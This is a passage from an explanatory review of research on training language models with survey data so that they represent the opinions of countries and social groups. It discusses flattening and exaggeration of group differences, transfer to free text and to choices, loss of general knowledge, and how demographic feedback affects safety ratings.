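The study tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions in six countries and on a 50-item personality test in three. Each model answered as 300 simulated people per country, using three kinds of prompt. In a separate test on altered human data, the score scaled roughly with the square of the size of the differences. The last column of the table gives estimates of the size of the models' differences based on this relationship.

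| Prompt | CDP | Approximate size of differences, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| An average person from the country | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| A short persona expanded into a profile | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1.0 times |
| A persona with many attributes | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times |

The detailed personas flattened countries the most for every model and survey. But they also produced the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers in six of eight comparisons, so a developer using only that measure would usually have chosen them.

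The two measures can disagree this much because differences between countries are small compared with the models' errors. On the World Values Survey questions, predicting the same average distribution for every country would give a divergence of only 0.022, although calculating that average requires real survey answers. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.085, about four times as high, and the median was 0.235.

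The exaggeration with the simplest prompt may come from flattening within countries. All 300 simulated people from a country received the same prompt, so their answers may have been nearly unanimous. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each country's most common answer predicts 100% and 0%. This removes the disagreement within both countries and turns a 10-point gap between them into a 100-point one. Checking for only one kind of flattening could mislead, so it makes sense to report CDP alongside a measure of variety within each group, such as how often two members give the same answer.

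Another serious limitation of CDP, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures the size of differences but not their direction, so a model that swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's would still score 100%. Detailed personas may also have caused such strong flattening partly because the researchers drew attributes such as religion and political leaning from the same list for every country, which would make the simulated Kenyans and Germans unrealistically alike.

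### Does training on surveys reduce stereotyping?

The evidence of misportrayal and flattening comes from prompted models. Training on surveys might reduce these faults, because it replaces a model's loose associations with answers that members of the group gave.

The training loss supports this reply. Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another agree with a statement. A model that predicts 80% and 20% has a Kullback–Leibler loss of 0.196 for each group, while one that predicts 50% for both has a loss of 0.0008. Training therefore strongly discourages invented differences, at least on the questions it covers. The survey shares also show disagreement within each group, which a stereotype leaves out.

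Skobelev and colleagues found that enough training on people's individual answers brought the variety of a model's responses close to the human level. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given raters' attributes or ID numbers came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts that people disagreed about. The ID numbers helped more, and the researchers suggest that learning from individuals' answers could avoid oversimplifying groups. But the benefit of the ID numbers came from people who were already in the training data.

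On new questions, a model may not be able to tell which of two groups supports a proposal. The loss is then usually lowest when it predicts something close to the average for both. If the groups split 80–20 and 20–80, predicting 50% for each has a loss of 0.19, whereas guessing at random which group is at 80% and which is at 20% has an average loss of 0.42. On unfamiliar topics, survey training may therefore replace caricature with flattening, where the model understates the differences between groups. A developer who checked only for exaggeration would count this as a success.

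The published results don't show how often this happens. In both Suh et al. and Cao et al., fine-tuning made the models more sensitive to the name in the prompt, but that is an improvement only if their answers had previously changed too little or in the wrong direction. Neither team measured exaggeration before and after training. Since SubPOP's developers have released their trained models, anyone with the survey data could calculate CDP for American groups and compare it with the original models' score.

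## Whether the gains carry over to free text and ordinary use

Most of the tests so far ask a model to choose among listed answers, but people mostly use chatbots to write, explain and advise. Suppose that, after training, a model matches our invented example exactly, giving probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the four answers to the survey question about women missing out on promotions. We still wouldn't know whether its replies would express the four views in those proportions when users ask about the subject in their own words. We also wouldn't know whether it could predict what people do, such as how many women complain after missing out, or give good advice to a woman in that position.

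A better survey score does not guarantee that a model will do better in free text or ordinary use. The training loss depends only on the probabilities of a few letters after a prompt in a fixed format, so it does not directly train the sentences the model writes elsewhere. Opinions also predict actions imperfectly, since someone who thinks discrimination is common may still never complain. A forecast of what Americans think is also of little use to someone who wants advice.

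### Survey training on a very small model

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, looked for both gains and side effects from this kind of training. Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model with one billion parameters, separately on OpinionQA and ProtoQA. The OpinionQA training didn't name groups, so the experiment concerns distributional pluralism and not steering. ProtoQA contains 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people in their own words. When people were asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards.

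For OpinionQA, Jo trained the probabilities of the answer letters towards the survey shares, much as Suh and colleagues did with SubPOP. The table shows the average Wasserstein distances.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| Same temperature for every question | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, tested on new questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last method needs the real answers to every question, so it can't predict answers to new questions. The second is a fair comparison for fine-tuning, and it achieved more than half of the improvement just by making an overconfident model less confident. Fine-tuning still did clearly better, so the model must also have learned something about which answers are popular.

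Jo then tested transfer between topics, using Pew surveys from 2016 to 2019 and questions about COVID-19 from 2020. A model trained on one of eight topics, such as religion or the environment, answered questions on the others. The distance fell in all but one combination. The largest gains were on trust in institutions, after training on either COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture surrounding technology, after training on technology companies and AI.

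Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely two topics are related. That is plausible, but making the model less overconfident would also improve its results on nearly every topic, related or not. Two of the three largest gains were on trust, which may have had the most room for improvement. It would be more informative to fit a temperature to the training topic, apply it to the original model, and compare that model with the fine-tuned one on the other topics.

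### From letters to written answers

The *Family Feud* data allowed Jo to train on words instead of letters. An answer can take several tokens, so the target has to follow the answer as the model writes it. Suppose that 60 of 100 people say "umbrella", 25 say "sunglasses" and 15 say "sun hat", and that the model splits these into "um" and "brella", "sun" and "glasses", and "sun" and "hat". The first token should then be "um" 60% of the time and "sun" 40% of the time. After "sun", the next token should be "glasses" 62.5% of the time and "hat" 37.5% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the share for that answer:

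P(sunglasses) = P(sun) × P(glasses | sun) = 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25

Jo gave the first token more weight in the loss, trying factors of 5, 10 and 20, because a mistake there affects everything that follows.

To score the model, Jo generated 100 answers to each question and used software to group those with similar meanings. Training on a tenth of the questions reduced the average total variation distance on new questions by 9%, from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched one that people had given fell from about 30% to 20%. The reduction in distance on OpinionQA was 41%, but the two tests use different measures, and the software's grouping errors count against the model in Jo's test.

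So training on short written answers improves short written answers, at least a little. This result doesn't show that training a model to pick answer letters changes what it writes. *Family Feud* answers are also only a word or two about everyday life, which makes them very different from a paragraph about abortion.

Jo came closer to testing this by asking the original and trained models eight open questions, 100 times each, and reading the responses for general trends. Among other things, the questions asked for the capital of France, a joke, and the models' thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare. The model trained on OpinionQA showed no discernible difference from the original.

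This result makes sense to Jo, because training on answer letters should not greatly change free text. The result is reassuring about side effects but discouraging for anyone who hopes survey training will make a chatbot's conversation more pluralistic, because a change in the model's opinions ought to show in replies about the death penalty and healthcare.

However, reading for general trends could easily miss a change in proportions. Sorting the 100 replies to each political question into "for", "against" and "neither" would give a much better answer. If half of a model's replies express a view, two sets of 100 replies would typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance, so a large change would be visible. One could then compare the shares with Pew's.

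Training a model on multiple-choice answer letters can also affect its free text. When Dierking and colleagues trained Llama this way, the views in its written responses shifted too. But their training consistently favoured one value, whereas training on survey shares pushes a model towards several answers at once. Even training directly on written responses is unreliable, because in Yao and colleagues' experiment the responses often left out the belief that the model had just stated.

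A model's ability to choose an answer for a group can also differ from its ability to write one. In Lin and Wei's tests on Reddit communities, DeepSeek-R1 ranked 14th of 17 models at picking the reply a community would prefer, but first by a wide margin at writing a reply in the community's style. Most of the other models had more similar ranks on the two tasks. Three language models judged the written replies. They may have given as much credit for good writing as for fidelity to the community, so members of the communities would be better judges.

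### From opinions to choices

A model that has learned what people say might also have learned how they decide. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets to test how well models simulate different kinds of human response. Besides opinion surveys, the datasets include gambles, moral dilemmas, personality tests, ratings of jokes and factual quizzes. The score compares the model's distance from the human answers with that of a uniform guess:

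S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

A perfect model scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance between a uniform guess and people's answers across the whole dataset, because the original formula would divide by zero when people's answers are uniform.

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall, and the best models scored only about 60 on OpinionQA. Scores rose with model size, so more recent models may well do better. The leading models did best on opinions and self-descriptions and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting how people rate jokes, whether they believe conspiracy theories, and how far they agree with manipulative attitudes. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes it harder for a model to answer as people with traits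 that the training discourages.

The choice questions are about hypothetical actions, so the drop appears even before anyone compares the models with real actions. The benchmark also can't show whether steering carries over to choices, because it tests named groups only on opinion surveys. On those surveys, naming a group lowered the scores of all five leading models, by an average of 1.2 points for gender and 9.9 points for religious practice. These drops are probably worst cases, because the researchers selected questions on which groups differ most.

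Training on behavior in one setting carried over only modestly to others. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on *SimBench*. That is better than its base model but only about half the 16.6 scored by the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Centaur's advantage was on questions that divide people, while instruction tuning helped most on questions where people agree.

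Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on a wider range of research. Their dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all on nationally representative US samples. In a typical experiment, participants read one of several texts, called conditions, then answered the same questions. The prompt includes a participant's age, sex, education, income, politics and other details, along with the text and the question, and the model predicts that person's answer.

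The researchers trained models on individual answers and tested three kinds of transfer. The table shows Wasserstein distances for Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Before | After | Uniform guess | Sampling floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions in familiar experiments | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| New questions in familiar experiments | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| New experiments | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

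As with countries and survey questions, the model did best when it had already seen answers to the same question.

On new experiments, fine-tuning reduced the larger Qwen2.5-14B's distance from 0.205 to 0.151, the 26% gain that Kolluri and colleagues highlight. However, asking the untrained model to reason before answering had already reduced the distance to 0.166. Compared with that prompt, fine-tuning cut the distance by 9% and closed 37% of the gap to the sampling floor. For Llama, it closed 43% of the equivalent gap, similar to what survey training achieved on new survey questions.

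These distances don't show whether a model can predict the difference a condition makes, which is what an experiment is meant to measure. Suppose one text leaves support for a policy at 50% and another raises it to 55%. A model that predicts 52.5% for both is off by only 2.5 points each time, but it misses the effect entirely. A model that predicts 45% and 50% is off by twice as much but gets the effect right. The very low distance for new conditions may partly reflect this, since a model could do well by repeating the answers from the other conditions. Comparing predicted and actual effects directly would show whether the model can predict them.

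Despite the paper's title, much of what Kolluri and colleagues' model predicts is what people say rather than what they do. One experiment shows participants an electric car and asks for their first reaction, and another asks how likely they would be to recommend studying history. Neither measures what participants went on to buy or recommend. The data also include only questions with a fixed set of answers, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to free text.

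### From predicting a population to helping its members

A model can get better at predicting a group's answers overall while getting worse at predicting those of individual members. As Qwen's distance fell in Kolluri and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy on individual answers (with partial credit for answers close on the scale) also fell, from 72.9% to 69.5%. Direct preference optimization on pairs of correct and incorrect answers raised accuracy to 74.0% but reduced the distance only to 0.181.

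The paper illustrates the conflict with an example in which ten men with the same profile answer a question on a scale from 0 to 2. Five choose 0, two choose 1 and three choose 2. A model that draws its answers in these proportions matches the group perfectly, but its average accuracy is 54%. A model that always answers 1 is 60% accurate, although only two of the ten men chose that answer.

An assistant talks to one person at a time. If it guesses that person's opinion by sampling from the group's opinions, it will often be wrong, and it can't avoid these errors while still matching the group. Distributional pluralism still has value, because a chatbot that nudges millions of users towards one opinion may do harm that can't be seen in any single conversation. But matching a group's opinions and predicting one person's opinion need different tests.

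Survey data record what people think about an issue, but knowing someone's opinion also doesn't establish what kind of reply they would find useful. A Catholic student writing an essay on assisted dying, for example, may want the strongest arguments on both sides and be annoyed by a reply that assumes a Catholic view.

### Does survey training make a model less knowledgeable?

Jo also used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, to check whether training damaged the general knowledge an assistant needs. After training on OpinionQA, the model was less accurate and less certain on almost all of the 15 randomly chosen subjects that Jo charts. After training on *Family Feud*, it became more accurate and more certain. Jo doesn't give overall scores, so the size of these changes is hard to judge.

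Jo's explanation is that OpinionQA and MMLU both use lettered options, and training on letters somehow interferes with how the model handles them elsewhere. *Family Feud* training doesn't involve the letters, and its questions about everyday life may be closer to general knowledge.

The model became less certain because it learned from split survey answers to spread its probability across the options. Flattening the probabilities without changing their order can't reduce accuracy, so training must also have changed which letter gets the highest probability.

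It could have done so by teaching the model to favor early answer letters, if many survey questions follow the pattern of the one Jo prints as an example. In that question, 53.8% of people chose A, and the shares fall steadily to 3.9% for D. Cao and colleagues' shuffling test showed that survey training can create such habits. Alternatively, the model may have learned to give the answer people find appealing instead of the correct one.

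The contrast with *Family Feud* supports Jo's explanation only weakly, because the datasets differ in subject and answer length as well as in the use of letters. It does count against the idea that any fine-tuning damages a model this small, since the two runs used similar numbers of training questions (about 1,050 from OpinionQA and 870 from *Family Feud*). Jo writes that it is unclear how to test the explanations more rigorously and suggests examining the model's internal workings, but simpler experiments could also help considerably.

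| Experiment | Result if the letters are to blame | Result if the opinions are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the same survey questions with the answers in words | MMLU accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Train on *Family Feud* questions with lettered options | Accuracy falls | Accuracy doesn't fall |
| Have the trained model answer MMLU in words | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |

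Shuffling the answer options during survey training would test the narrower explanation that the model had learned to prefer certain letters. If shuffling prevented the loss, the fix would take almost no extra effort.

Losing knowledge could also make a model worse at simulating people. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between *SimBench* scores and scores on MMLU-Pro, a related test. But a correlation across models doesn't show how training changes a single model, and in Jo's experiment survey answers improved while knowledge declined. More varied training data may also prevent the decline, since Spectrum Tuning left general ability at about the level of the base models.

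The *Family Feud* model had different problems. Its replies were shorter, it broke off about one in three stories early, and its jokes consistently had a setup but no punchline. Jo describes this as a loss of creative ability. But the training data consisted of very short answers followed by a stop marker, so the model may just have learned to stop too soon. Its jokes were actually more varied than the original model's, which were mostly of one type. Preventing the model from stopping early would show whether it could still finish them.

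### Safety and whose feedback counts

Feedback from different groups could also change how safe a model is. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses.

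The groups judged the same responses differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds and not average ratings.)

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberal instead of conservative feedback raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white instead of Black participants' feedback raised it by 4.6. One possible reason is that conservatives and Black participants had rated the original responses as more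 emotionally aware, so training on their ratings changed the models less.

How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than which group gave the feedback. The next table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
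| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

In Ali and colleagues' study, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, although an average doesn't record who disagreed or why. The benefit may therefore come from preserving how strongly people felt, which would also explain why a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no scale did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The poor result for unanimous ratings is unsurprising, because people disagreed about 85% of the time, which would leave only about 260 responses to train on.

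The clearest trade-off in the paper is between training goals. Training on toxicity alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness together lowered it by only 0.159. The combined training was not significantly better for emotional awareness either.

Minimizing toxicity also conflicts with inclusivity, though Ali and colleagues don't frame it this way. A developer who wanted the lowest toxicity score would train on women's ratings and discard men's. The score also depends on GPT-4o-mini's toxicity judgments, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. When groups disagree about what is toxic, relying on a single judge favors the group whose views match its ratings.

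The experiment also produced a separate model for each group rather than one model that can represent several, so it can't show whether a steerable or distributionally pluralistic model would be more or less safe than an ordinary assistant.

### No tests with real users

None of the training studies described so far gave a pluralism-trained model to ordinary people for their own tasks. The human ratings of Spectrum Tuning came closest, but rating a response to someone else's prompt is different from relying on a chatbot for advice.

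A proper test would randomly give people either the trained model or the original, without telling them which, and compare how useful they found each one after several weeks. People could also judge whether replies written from their own social group's point of view represent it fairly, and researchers could ask both models factual questions to check for any loss of knowledge.

Such a trial would be expensive. If 70% of a group's members were satisfied with the original model, reliably detecting a rise to 75% would take about 1,250 people per version, or 2,500 per group. Covering 22 groups, as in SubPOP, could take up to 55,000 participants, though fewer would be needed if people who belong to several groups were counted in each.
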